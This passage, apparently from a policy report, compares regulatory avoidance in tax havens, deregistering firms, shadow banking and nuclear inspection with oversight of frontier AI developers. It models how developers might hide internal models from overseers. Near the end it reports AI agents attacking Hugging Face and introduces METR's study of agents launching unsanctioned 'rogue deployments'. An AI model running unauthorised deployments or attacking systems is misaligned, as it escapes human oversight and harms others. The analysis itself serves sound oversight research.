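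They recommended a comprehensive agreement in place of piecemeal treaties, so that depositors would have nowhere to move their money. Governments later adopted something close to this in the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, which began operating in 2017 and now covers more than 100 jurisdictions. Banks report foreign customers' accounts every year without waiting for a request. Casi, Spengel and Stage found in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020) that deposits in offshore centres fell as a result, with signs that some of the money went to the United States, the largest country outside the system. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in under ten years. Stricter and wider oversight therefore seems to have displaced proportionately less money than the weak treaties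 did, and the largest remaining leak was through the United States.

AI work is probably harder to move across a border than bank deposits are. A depositor can move a large sum with one instruction, and dozens of havens compete for the business. A frontier developer would have to move thousands of employees or find data centres in another country. Deposits are a better comparison for keeping a model inside the company. Deciding not to release a model takes little more effort than moving a deposit, and where a law's duties apply only on release, an unreleased model is as free of duties as a deposit in a haven without a treaty.

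### Companies that stopped reporting after Sarbanes-Oxley

Publicly traded American companies normally have to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased the penalties for executives and the demands on auditors and directors. Section 404, which covers internal financial controls, became notorious for its cost.

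A company could escape all of this by "going dark". It filed a one-page form to end its SEC registration, and its shares kept trading in less regulated markets. To qualify, it needed fewer than 300 shareholders of record, or fewer than 500 if its assets were small. A broker holding shares for thousands of clients counted as one shareholder, so a company could have far more investors than the limit and still qualify.

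*Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) identified 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, meaning they stopped reporting to the US Securities and Exchange Commission while their shares kept trading. It also counted companies that went private, where a small group of investors bought out the others and the shares stopped trading.

| Year | Went dark | Went private |
|---|---|---|
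| 1998 | 28 | 23 |
| 1999 | 29 | 54 |
| 2000 | 14 | 72 |
| 2001 | 43 | 81 |
| 2002 | 65 | 61 |
| 2003 | 183 | 79 |
| 2004 | 122 | 66 |

The number of companies going dark almost tripled in the first full year after the Act, while the number going private rose by about 30% and stayed just below its 2001 level. A weak stock market might also have driven companies out, so Leuz and colleagues controlled for market returns, the number of new share offerings and the long-run trend. They still found about ten extra departures a month after the Act. The timing also matches the history of Section 404, as departures increased after the SEC proposed its rules in October 2002 and fell after February 2004, when it extended the deadline and small companies began to expect some relief.

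#### Cost or scrutiny?

Managers nearly always said they left to save money. Leuz and colleagues compared the companies that left with 2,061 others that qualified to leave but kept reporting, and found considerable support for this explanation. The companies that went dark were smaller, had performed worse and were closer to bankruptcy. In an average year, a qualifying company had a 2.8% chance of going dark. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on a standard measure of financial distress raised that chance by 60%.

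The savings explain only part of why companies went dark. Companies were also more likely to do so if they generated more cash than they had reason to invest, given their industry, which makes it easier for managers to spend the money on themselves. Moving between the same two percentiles on this measure raised the chance of going dark by 36%. The effect was larger in companies with few independent directors. Large gaps between reported profits and actual cash flow, a possible sign of manipulated accounts, raised the chance by 14%.

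Companies were also less likely to go dark if their home state would still require them to give shareholders financial accounts. That would fit a desire to escape scrutiny, since going dark in such a state hid less. Leuz and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may instead have stayed because they could not save the whole cost of reporting, but they think state requirements were too light for the remaining cost to matter much.

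After the Act, financial distress became a weaker predictor of going dark and surplus cash a stronger one. This suggests that some managers took their companies dark to avoid the new scrutiny as well as the new expense, although the shift is clear for only some of the measures. A separate study also called *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Marosi and Massoud, 2007) likewise found that compliance costs helped drive the decision, and that companies were more likely to leave if insiders owned more of the shares and institutions owned fewer.

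Share prices fell by about 7.5% on the day companies announced the decision and the day after, and by nearly 10% over two weeks. The fall was smaller where shareholders had to approve the transaction or tender their shares, and smaller for banks, which still had to report to their own regulators. Investors may have learned from the announcement that the company's prospects were worse than they had thought, so the fall does not prove that managers had something to hide.

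Afterwards, only 44 of the 484 companies posted financial statements online. When the researchers telephoned, 22 were willing to send accounts to a potential investor, including five of the 44. Posting accounts on a website costs almost nothing for a company that must still keep books for its own purposes.

#### A departure that left a record

Deregistration is the closest parallel to a developer that keeps its best model for internal use. The companies stayed in business at the same address with the same staff, but outsiders could no longer see what they were doing. It also shows that the rules on who may leave an oversight regime can matter as much as how burdensome the regime is. In March 2007 the SEC made it much easier for foreign companies to end their registration, and more exchange-listed ones did so in 2007 and 2008 than from 2002 until the change.

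Cost is a weaker motive for avoiding oversight in frontier AI than it was in finance. Section 404 hurt small companies because much of the expense was fixed, but audit fees are a minor expense for a frontier developer. If oversight led one to keep its models internal, the reason would more likely be the scrutiny or the risk that an overseer would block a release.

Leaving was also public. Every company that went dark filed a form, so Leuz and colleagues could count them and shareholders could sell their shares in response the same day. A developer that decides against releasing a model files nothing, and investors may never learn that the model exists. The SEC also lost less information than an AI regulator might. Leuz and colleagues expected little effect on the market as a whole, because the companies that left were minor, while the Act made the remaining companies disclose more. The AI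 industry has only a few frontier developers, so withholding a single model could hide a large part of the frontier.

### Mortgage lending moves outside the banks

Regulators require banks, which take deposits, to hold capital against losses. Non-bank lenders, or "shadow banks", take no deposits and avoid many of these rules. They typically raise money for a mortgage, sell the loan soon afterwards and use the proceeds to make the next one. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* that these lenders nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015.

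Banks faced stricter regulation in those years, but online lending also became much better, and a lender such as Quicken Loans could approve a borrower without a branch. Anyone who compared only the start and end of the period would have credited regulation with growth that technology caused. The same problem would arise if AI developers released fewer models after a new law, because safety worries and the value of models for research would be changing at the same time.

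Buchak and colleagues separated the causes in two stages, first looking at where banks had come under more pressure. They examined four new burdens, which varied across the country because local banks differed in how much capital they held, how exposed they were to lawsuits over earlier mortgages and which agency supervised them. If regulation was driving the change, banks should have retreated most where the burden on them grew most, and non-banks should have gained there. Online lending, by contrast, was available almost everywhere. The predicted pattern appeared for all four burdens, although non-banks replaced only part of the lending that banks gave up.

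These comparisons show that regulation had an effect, but not how much of the national growth it caused. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a mathematical model of the mortgage market in which borrowers choose among banks, online lenders and other non-banks based on interest rates and convenience. They fitted the model to the market shares and interest rates of the time. They could then change regulation or technology separately and work out how the market would have developed.

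The published estimate is that regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth in the non-banks' share and technology for about 30%. As an example with invented figures, if the share rose by 20 percentage points and the model produced a rise of 12 points when only regulation changed, regulation would account for 60% of the growth.

The division depends on the model's assumptions, such as how strongly borrowers respond to interest rates. In an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues put the figures at 55% and 35%. Regulation mattered more in both versions, but the difference between them is a reason not to treat either estimate as exact.

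#### What non-banks could not take over

Displacement also had a limit. In later work, first called *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak and colleagues found that non-banks replace banks in mortgages that are easy to sell, but not in loans that a lender has to keep on its own books, because non-banks lack the deposits to fund them. They also found that disruptions to the market for selling loans affected lending far more than changes in capital requirements did. Non-banks could expand because others, often companies backed by the US government, were ready to buy their loans.

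Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the non-bank lender. If the law burdened the largest developers heavily, a small start-up could not take over a very expensive training run that needs a huge data centre. It might take over cheaper work, such as adapting a downloadable model for a particular customer. Current American laws exempt companies below a revenue threshold from most duties, so this work could shift to smaller companies without moving abroad or being hidden.

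Researchers could measure how mortgage lending shifted to companies with fewer rules because American lenders of any size, banks or not, report most home loans individually to a public database. AI has no such database, and its few frontier developers mostly sell in the same markets, so researchers would struggle to repeat the analysis.

### Iraq and the limits of inspecting declared sites

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty long before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. Under the rules of the time, they mostly went to the places where Iraq kept the nuclear material it had declared, and when they checked that material, they found no discrepancies in the accounts.

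After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers as a condition of the ceasefire. They found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre inspectors had been visiting before the war, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

In AI oversight terms, the inspectors had good visibility of declared work and almost none of undeclared work. Their reports were accurate but covered only whether the declared material was still there. Foreign governments had nevertheless taken some reassurance from them about undeclared work.

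Iraq hid its nuclear programme because it wanted a weapon that it had promised not to build. Inspections before 1991 were light, so strict oversight cannot explain the secrecy. A friendlier inspector with the same access would have missed the programme too. The case therefore counts against the idea that cooperation alone keeps development visible to overseers. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's own list of its models is in much the same position as the IAEA was at Tuwaitha.

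The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its ordinary inspection arrangements. A country that does so must report more of its nuclear industry, including research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples from the surroundings, which may contain traces of undeclared activity. But the Protocol is voluntary, so governments with the most to hide can refuse it or stop applying it.

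Iraq is an imperfect guide to AI. Armies that had just defeated the country backed the inspectors in 1991, and no AI regulator will have that kind of support. The inspectors were also looking for factories and a substance that leaves physical traces, whereas a trained model is a file that a company can copy to another building in an afternoon. Training uses a lot of electricity and many chips, but these look much the same whatever the company is training.

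### Iran since June 2025

Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. Seventeen months later it couldn't say where most of the country's enriched uranium was.

According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency reported on 13 November 2026 that inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or determine where another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material is. Iran had enriched the first stock to as much as 60%, and a bomb generally needs about 90%. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in 2025 that this stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

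The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, which is a statement about what inspectors can check. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the report as published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, points out that this doesn't prove that Iran has diverted anything to a weapon.

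Nuclear inspection depends on an unbroken record of where material is, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that confidence in the inventory declines the longer inspectors go without tracking the material. If the inspectors returned, they would have to find the uranium, measure it again and account for what had happened to it since inspections stopped.

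#### Strikes, sanctions and inspection

The sequence of events in Tabnak and the other reports suggests that Iran's decision to shut the inspectors out had a more complicated cause than intrusive inspection.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations because since 2019 it had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day the IAEA had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. The war therefore caused the first loss of access, before Iran had passed any law against inspection.

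On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. But on 9 September, within three months of the war, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Castanet reports that inspectors then visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran, but Iran did not let them into the bombed ones.

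Sanctions interrupted the recovery. European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions in late September, partly because Iran had not resumed full cooperation, and Iran responded by no longer implementing the Cairo agreement. Inspectors were still travelling to a site in Isfahan on 12 November. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over that day.

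A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors visited Bushehr that month but have had no access to any other facility.

The order of events can't prove what Iran would have done without each one, but earlier disputes give some idea. In 2006, after the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In 2021 it stopped again to press for relief from American sanctions. Nobody was bombing its nuclear sites either time, and inspectors kept visiting the declared ones. The IAEA seems to have lost its additional access because of diplomatic and economic pressure on Iran, but it lost most of its ordinary access only after the strikes.

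Inspection did contribute in one way, by giving Iran a reason to see an inspector's report as a step towards a strike. The Business Times notes that military action has followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, although the findings may not have influenced the decisions to attack. Iran argues that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. It also objects to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, which it said might encourage inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi wrote to promise that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

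There is little evidence that intrusive inspection alone drives a government to restrict inspectors' access. Iran tolerated near-daily visits for years, but became much less willing to do so when it came to believe that its enemies were using the results to attack it. It may also have welcomed a pretext for restricting access, since uncertainty about its uranium could be useful in negotiations.

No AI developer faces anything like this. Unlike a sovereign state, a company answers to regulators that can fine it or compel its executives to testify. But some of the deepest access to AI developers so far, including for the investigations inside Anthropic and OpenAI, has depended on the company's consent. If findings from a voluntary evaluation led directly to an order like the one that closed Fable 5, a developer could legally refuse the next evaluation.

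### What made displacement large or small

Harsher rules did not reliably displace more activity. The 2009 treaties were only a weak threat to tax evaders, who still moved their money because they could always switch to a haven without a treaty at almost no cost. Automatic exchange of bank information was a much greater threat and left them fewer places to go. Displacement was largest where a rule had an obvious gap and people could exploit it without changing the activity itself.

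Firms' dependence on other people limited how much activity escaped oversight. Non-banks could take over only loans they could sell, and a company that stopped filing public reports immediately lost part of its share price. An AI developer that needs customers, investors and rented chips faces similar limits on moving abroad. Those limits matter less if it only wants to delay a release by six months, because it can keep selling its older models.

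A third condition is what the overseer can do with the findings. After penalties rose, the companies with most reason to fear scrutiny, and not just its cost, made up a larger share of those going dark. Iran cut back its cooperation each time a foreign government or the IAEA's board increased the pressure. But Iraq hid far more from inspectors who posed almost no threat to it, so neither case shows that overseers should give up penalties.

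How much an overseer can still see after an activity moves also depends on whether the destination keeps records. American mortgages that moved to less regulated lenders still appeared in a public database, but French money that moved to Singapore was no longer visible to anyone who could tax it. A model that a developer keeps internal is more like the money in Singapore, unless a law such as California's requires the company to report on internal use.

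## When would a stricter overseer see less?

A stricter overseer sees less when the work its demands drive away outweighs what its deeper inspections reveal about the work that stays. Economists of law enforcement have worked out two ways this could happen. Larger penalties give people a reason to spend more on avoiding detection, and they can also discourage a company from looking for its own mistakes. In AI, the outcome depends heavily on how likely an overseer is to find undeclared work. If that chance is tiny, strict oversight can greatly reduce what an overseer sees, but a moderate chance may be enough to make strictness worthwhile.

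*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a critique of risk-based AI regulation, argues that when duties grow with assessed risk, developers have reasons to move work to other organisations or countries and to replace regulated practices with less visible ones. It treats this as rational behaviour for competing developers. The economics of enforcement helps show when the incentive is strong enough to matter.

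### How offenders respond to higher fines

Much of the economic theory of law enforcement builds on a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. In Becker's account, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A $1 million fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected penalty as a $10 million fine with a 1% chance, but the second needs far fewer inspectors. Becker therefore favoured large fines and little detection.

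In Becker's model, offenders do nothing to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let them spend money on avoiding detection and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, illustrates the reasoning with a fine of $100,000. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender. If the fine doubles, the same cut is worth $2,000, so the offender will spend more on it, and society gains nothing from that spending.

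Malik's result is that a higher fine can lead people to waste money on concealment, even while it reduces offending. It doesn't show that high fines are self-defeating. The result also depends on his assumption that the state cannot make concealment less effective, and on avoidance not being punishable itself, as with his examples of radar detectors and lobbying for lax enforcement. An AI overseer might be able to make hiding harder and to punish it.

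Sanchirico explains why a higher fine should still deter a rational offender. The offender already spends the amount on concealment that minimises the sum of that spending and the expected fine. When the fine goes up, no amount of concealment brings that sum below its old level. The offence becomes less attractive, though by less than it would if nobody could hide.

Nussim and Tabbach's *Deterrence and avoidance* (2009) reaches the stronger conclusion that more punishment or enforcement can increase crime under some conditions. This could happen, for example, if a company pays for concealment once and then uses it repeatedly. In an invented example, a developer faces a $1 million fine for each undeclared project, with a 30% chance of detection. Separate servers and a separate team would cost $1 million and reduce the chance to 3%. With two such projects, concealment would save only $540,000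 in expected fines, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the fine rises to $3 million, concealment would save $1.62 million and be worth buying. A third undeclared project would then add $90,000 in expected fines, compared with $300,000 before the fine rose.

In this example, hiding now costs more overall, as Sanchirico's reasoning implies, but the next hidden project costs less. The example works only if the one-off cost is fairly large and the concealment works very well. A developer may have already paid much of that one-off cost to keep its internal work secret from competitors.

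Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that concealment is not pure waste. Because it burdens offenders, it works as a kind of punishment, and it can burden society less than prison does. He concludes that if prison is the only punishment available, sentences should be as long as possible, even though offenders will try to avoid them. But this argument is about the total burden on society. It is of little help to an overseer whose main aim is to know what a developer is doing, because the concealment still works.

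A company can conceal part of a project as well as the whole. Sanchirico describes companies that avoid creating evidence in the first place. Lawyers routinely advise clients not to put things in writing, and the railway company Union Pacific, facing lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". This caution makes the companies' own work harder, because staff need records to remember decisions and coordinate. An AI developer could likewise declare a model to its overseer but discuss the model's most worrying behaviour only in meetings where nobody takes minutes.

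### Companies that avoid looking

Unlike the offender in Malik's account, who knows what he has done, a company often doesn't know what its employees have done, so it has to decide how hard to look.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyses how criminal liability affects a company's decision to monitor its employees. A company that is liable for its employees' crimes has a reason to prevent them, but monitoring can also produce evidence that the authorities later use against the company. Suppose employees commit ten offences a year and the authorities learn of 20% of them, so the company can expect two fines. If it audits its staff, offences fall to six, but the audits leave records and the authorities now learn of half. The company can then expect three fines, so it pays more even though its employees commit fewer offences. Raising the fine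 makes the audits even less attractive.

If the audits reduced offences to three, the company could expect only 1.5 fines, fewer than without audits. The perverse result requires monitoring to expose offences faster than it prevents them. The company must also be liable however hard it tried to prevent the offence, and must pay the same fine whether or not it monitored. Arlen proposed changing that last condition by making the fine depend on the company's monitoring effort. If a company that audited paid half the usual fine for each offence, its three fines would add up to 1.5 full ones, less than the two it could expect without audits.

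AI developers face a similar choice when they test their own models. California's quarterly summaries describe a developer's own assessments of risk, so a developer that fears the consequences of a bad result could run fewer or easier tests. The overseer would then learn less about each model, even if every model were on its list and every statement about them were true.

The comparison is imperfect because a dangerous capability isn't a crime, and a developer has its own reasons to find out what its models can do. It would want to know whether a model was likely to sabotage the developer's code. But it may have less interest in a careful estimate of how much a model could help an outsider build a weapon, particularly if the estimate could block a release.

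### Lower penalties for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an enforcer could get offenders to come forward without weakening deterrence. The enforcer keeps the maximum penalty for offenders who stay silent, and charges those who report themselves the amount they would have expected to pay anyway. If *p* is the chance of detection and *F* the maximum fine, the reduced penalty is

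r = p × F

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies, of which 100 break a rule. It inspects a random 20% of them at $50,000 each, for $10 million in total, and fines each offender it catches $10 million. An offender's expected fine is therefore $2 million, so the regulator offers a penalty of $2 million, or slightly less, to any company that reports itself. All 100 offenders accept. The regulator then inspects 20% of the other 900 for $9 million. Breaking the rule costs a company as much as before, so no additional companies break it, and the regulator saves $1 million.

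The discount for self-reporting works only because companies that stay silent still risk a fine. If the regulator stopped inspecting, the expected fine for staying silent would fall to zero and no company would accept the discount.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes that offenders care only about their average loss, inspections always reveal the truth, and fines cost nothing to impose. They then relax these assumptions. If offenders dislike risk, self-reporting has a further benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking inspection. If inspectors make mistakes, self-reporting saves even more, because the regulator has to inspect more often to deter the same number of offences. But the regulator also has to process cases for offenders it would otherwise never have caught, who make up 80% of offenders in the example. Each report there saves $10,000 in expected inspection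 costs, so the scheme loses money if a case costs more than $12,500 to process.

Self-reporting may save nothing if the enforcer has to keep watching anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police posted beside a road, who would still be needed even if some drivers announced in advance that they planned to speed. An evaluator stationed in a developer's office is in a similar position.

Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some offenders stay silent. The discount for reporting may be too small, they may underestimate the risk of getting caught, or they may know that they are harder to catch than most. The last reason is the most troublesome for AI. If a developer believes its hidden work has only a 5% chance of discovery, it expects to pay $500,000 by staying silent, so it will refuse to report itself for a $2 million fine. The regulator could lower that fine to $500,000, but companies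 that are easier to catch could then pay that too, and the rule would deter them less.

An AI developer may also lose more than the penalty by reporting. Kaplow and Shavell consider an offender who pays the penalty and faces no further consequences. But a developer that reports a worrying model may expose trade secrets or lose permission to release the model, and a discount on a fine wouldn't make up for those losses.

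When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several offences, they find that people who report no offence should be inspected most often, and those who report the worst one should never be inspected. An AI overseer would also have good reason to check a developer that reported no problems, but it could not stop inspecting one that reported a dangerous AI model, because the AI model would still be there.

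### An illustrative model of visibility

These three results affect different parts of what an overseer sees. Malik's offenders make undeclared work harder to find. Arlen's company learns less about itself, so an overseer who relies on its records learns less too. Kaplow and Shavell's discount encourages disclosure. A simple model shows how such effects combine:

V = s·d + (1 − s)·u

*V* is total visibility, *s* is the share of work that a developer declares, *d* is how deeply the overseer sees into declared work, and *u* is the chance that it sees undeclared work. All four range from 0 to 1. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for any AI developer.

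Suppose that under cooperative oversight a developer declares 90% of its work. The overseer sees 60% of what matters about the declared work and has a 5% chance of seeing the undeclared work.

V = (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.545

Under adversarial oversight the developer declares only half its work, but the overseer sees 90% of what matters about that half.

V = (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.475

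The adversarial overseer understands each declared project much better but sees less in total. To see as much as the cooperative overseer, it would need the developer to declare about 58% of its work.

The result changes if overseers can find undeclared work. With *u* at 0.3 under both approaches, cooperative visibility is 0.57 and adversarial visibility is 0.60. The adversarial overseer gains more because more work is undeclared under adversarial oversight. The break-even share also falls to 45%. If the other numbers stay the same, the two approaches tie when *u* is 0.225.

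Giving both overseers the same *u* may be unfair to the adversarial one, since its independent checks are partly meant to find undeclared work. But assuming it has greater depth may be too generous if developers respond by testing less, as Arlen's argument suggests. For each assumption, the table includes a version that changes it.

| Assumption | Cooperative V | Adversarial V | Declared share at which adversarial oversight breaks even |
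|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.05 for both | 0.545 | 0.475 | 58% |
| u = 0.3 for both | 0.57 | 0.60 | 45% |
| u = 0.05 cooperative, 0.3 adversarial | 0.545 | 0.60 | 41% |
| u = 0.05 for both, but adversarial depth is only 0.7 | 0.545 | 0.375 | 76% |

In the last row, the adversarial overseer gains little depth, so it can't afford to lose much declared work.

*u* might also fall as developers move work out of sight. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when different tax dodges carry the same penalty, rational taxpayers choose the ones hardest for the government to detect. If developers do the same, they will move projects to the places an overseer is least able to search. Suppose *u* is 0.3 under cooperative oversight but falls to 0.1 under adversarial oversight for this reason. Visibility is then 0.50 under adversarial oversight and 0.57 under cooperative oversight,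 so the cooperative overseer again sees more.

### What total visibility leaves out

The model counts all work equally, but an overseer cares much more about some of it. Suppose a hostile developer hides the most dangerous tenth of its work and declares the rest. A cooperative overseer has a total visibility of 0.545 but sees only 5% of the dangerous work. A stricter overseer who is no better at finding undeclared work sees the same 5%. This developer would have hidden the dangerous work from any overseer, so being strict doesn't make the overseer less informed about it.

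A developer that is wary of overseers but not hostile might declare all its dangerous work to a cooperative overseer, who would see 60% of what matters about it. If strict oversight leads this developer to declare only half, and *u* is still 0.05, the figure falls to 47.5%. So an overseer who becomes stricter without getting better at detection sees no more of the hostile developer's work and less of the wary one's. If the stricter overseer also raises *u* to 0.3, it still sees 60% of the wary developer's dangerous work, and it sees 30% of the hostile developer's instead of 5%. The argument that hostile developers hide under any regime therefore supports better detection, but gives little support to harsher demands on work that developers already declare.

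Developers' declarations can also be false. A developer might tell the overseer that a model only drafts code when it also launches training runs. If a quarter of what the cooperative overseer thinks it sees is false, its true depth is 0.45 and its visibility falls from 0.545 to 0.41, below the adversarial overseer's 0.475. The two overseers already tie when about 13% is false, provided the adversarial one catches every such error.

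An overseer wants fewer dangerous projects as well as a clear view of them. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous projects and a cooperative overseer sees six of them. Under a stricter regime, the developer abandons six projects and hides three of the remaining four. The overseer now sees 25% of the dangerous projects instead of 60%, but there are six fewer of them, and three are hidden instead of four. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* makes a related point about people who change their conduct to escape a penalty. This can defeat the law, but "sometimes this is deterrence". If a developer responds to a rule by replacing a risky project with a safer one that the rule doesn't cover, the overseer may see less even though the rule is working.

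It is uncertain how much deterrence to expect. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews research on crime and concludes that sanctions frequently deter and that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. For companies, however, Khanna reports in *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* that earlier studies, including his own, found little reason to think that criminal liability deters much more than civil liability does. This is a reason not to rely on harsher labels for the same misconduct, but it doesn't show that companies ignore penalties.

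Finally, which overseer sees more can depend on the developer. Suppose we add a second developer to the first example, one that declares 30% of its work under either regime, with *u* at 0.05. The cooperative overseer's visibility into the second developer is 0.215 and the adversarial overseer's is 0.305. If the two developers do the same amount of work, average visibility is 0.38 under the cooperative overseer and 0.39 under the adversarial one. An overseer who was cooperative with the first developer and adversarial with the second would get 0.425. Graduated enforcement, in which an overseer becomes stricter in response to a developer's conduct, is attractive for this reason, but it is difficult because a developer with something to hide will try to look like the first one.

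### Which part of strictness drives work away?

The model takes the declared share as given, but a developer chooses it. A developer deciding whether to declare a project would compare two costs. Declaring brings a burden *B*, which includes staff time, leaked secrets and whatever happens if the overseer finds a problem. Hiding brings a chance *u* of a penalty *P* for concealment, along with the cost *A* of keeping the project hidden. The developer declares when

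B < (u × P) + A

Suppose declaring a project would cost a developer $5 million, while hiding it would cost $2 million plus a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty. The expected cost of hiding is $3 million, so the developer hides the project. If the chance of discovery rises to 30%, the expected cost of hiding rises to $8 million, and the developer declares. If the chance stays at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to make the developer declare. New York's largest fine for a repeat violation, $3 million, would add only $150,000 to the expected cost of hiding at a 5% chance of discovery.

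Severe penalties can therefore raise or lower the declared share, depending on what they punish. A severe penalty for a problem in declared work adds to *B* and gives the developer a reason to hide, while a severe penalty for concealment gives it a reason to declare. A law that fines a developer heavily for an unsafe model but lightly for failing to declare it encourages the developer to hide it. *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime* (Stanley, 1995) concludes on theoretical grounds that when penalties lead offenders to conceal, society can always change them to remove that incentive and be better off.

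Sanchirico is more doubtful about using penalties to control concealment. A penalty for covering up an offence also encourages offenders to cover up the cover-up, punishing that encourages a third layer of concealment, and so on. In theory each layer would need a heavier penalty than the one before, but investigators can hardly tell the layers apart. He would keep these penalties and accepts that they help to deter the original offence, but he prefers to make concealment less productive. For example, if an employee can bargain for leniency with copies of incriminating documents, the company gets less protection from ordering its staff to destroy them. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, similarly find that regulating avoidance beforehand, where feasible, reduces the incentive to engage in it.

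Intrusive inspections also add to *B*, even for companies that follow the rules, because they put trade secrets at risk. But they don't necessarily drive work away. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, and Iran allowed near-daily nuclear inspections for years before restricting them in response to foreign pressure. These cases suggest that the consequences of an inspection can matter more than the inspection itself. They can't establish that for AI, because the two companies chose their evaluators and could limit what those evaluators saw.

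Suspicion seems the least likely of the three to reduce the declared share, because checking a developer's claims against independent evidence raises *u*. It can still add to *B* if the developer has to prove everything it says. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) warns that shifting the burden of proof to AI providers may raise the cost of entering the market and strengthen already well-resourced companies. The largest developers could probably afford to supply the proof, so this cost is more likely to keep smaller rivals out of the market than to make developers hide frontier work.

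On this reasoning, an overseer would see least if it punished declared problems severely but had little ability to find undeclared ones. A federal ban on releasing unsafe models would come close to this if officials could not find out which models a company kept for internal use. However, the reasoning assumes that developers decide what to disclose by weighing the consequences, and managers may resent an accusatory overseer enough to withhold information even when sharing it would benefit them.

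### The best case for each overseer

An advocate of cooperation would first argue that a frontier developer can easily keep a model to itself, which may make *u* very low. Much of the most useful information is also hard to compel, because an overseer can't ask for a strange result it has never heard of. An engineer who trusts the overseer may mention the result, while one who expects it to lead to a fine will answer only the questions she is asked. A stricter overseer would then see declared work in slightly more depth but lose the candour that helped it understand that work.

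An advocate of strictness would reply that the cooperative overseer can't tell whether the developer declares 90% of its work or 40%. At 40%, cooperative visibility is only 0.27, but the overseer's files may look just as complete. Its relations with the developer may also be just as friendly, because it never finds anything to dispute. An overseer can learn how much it is missing only through evidence that the developer doesn't control, and a hostile developer won't consent to having it collected. On this view, it is worth losing some candour for a better chance of finding what a developer would never have volunteered.

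Fines and release bans give wary developers a reason to fear disclosure, so the advocate of cooperation is more persuasive about them. The advocate of strictness is more persuasive about independent checks, because neither overseer can estimate *s* without them. But some checks may not work without the developer's help. If an overseer can account for a developer's computing power only from the developer's own records, a developer that stops cooperating also reduces *u*.

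## What do outsiders learn about internal models, with and without cooperation?

Outsiders have learned the most about internal models from companies that gave them access. In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their strongest internal models so it could study what the models might do without waiting for a release. But cooperation did not reveal that summer's two best-known failures in time to stop them. Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Australia heard about a breach of its Medicare statistics portal 83 days after it happened. Subpoenas and other legal demands have added very little to the public record so far.

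### METR's study of four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot study of the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, answers this for 16 February to 16 March.

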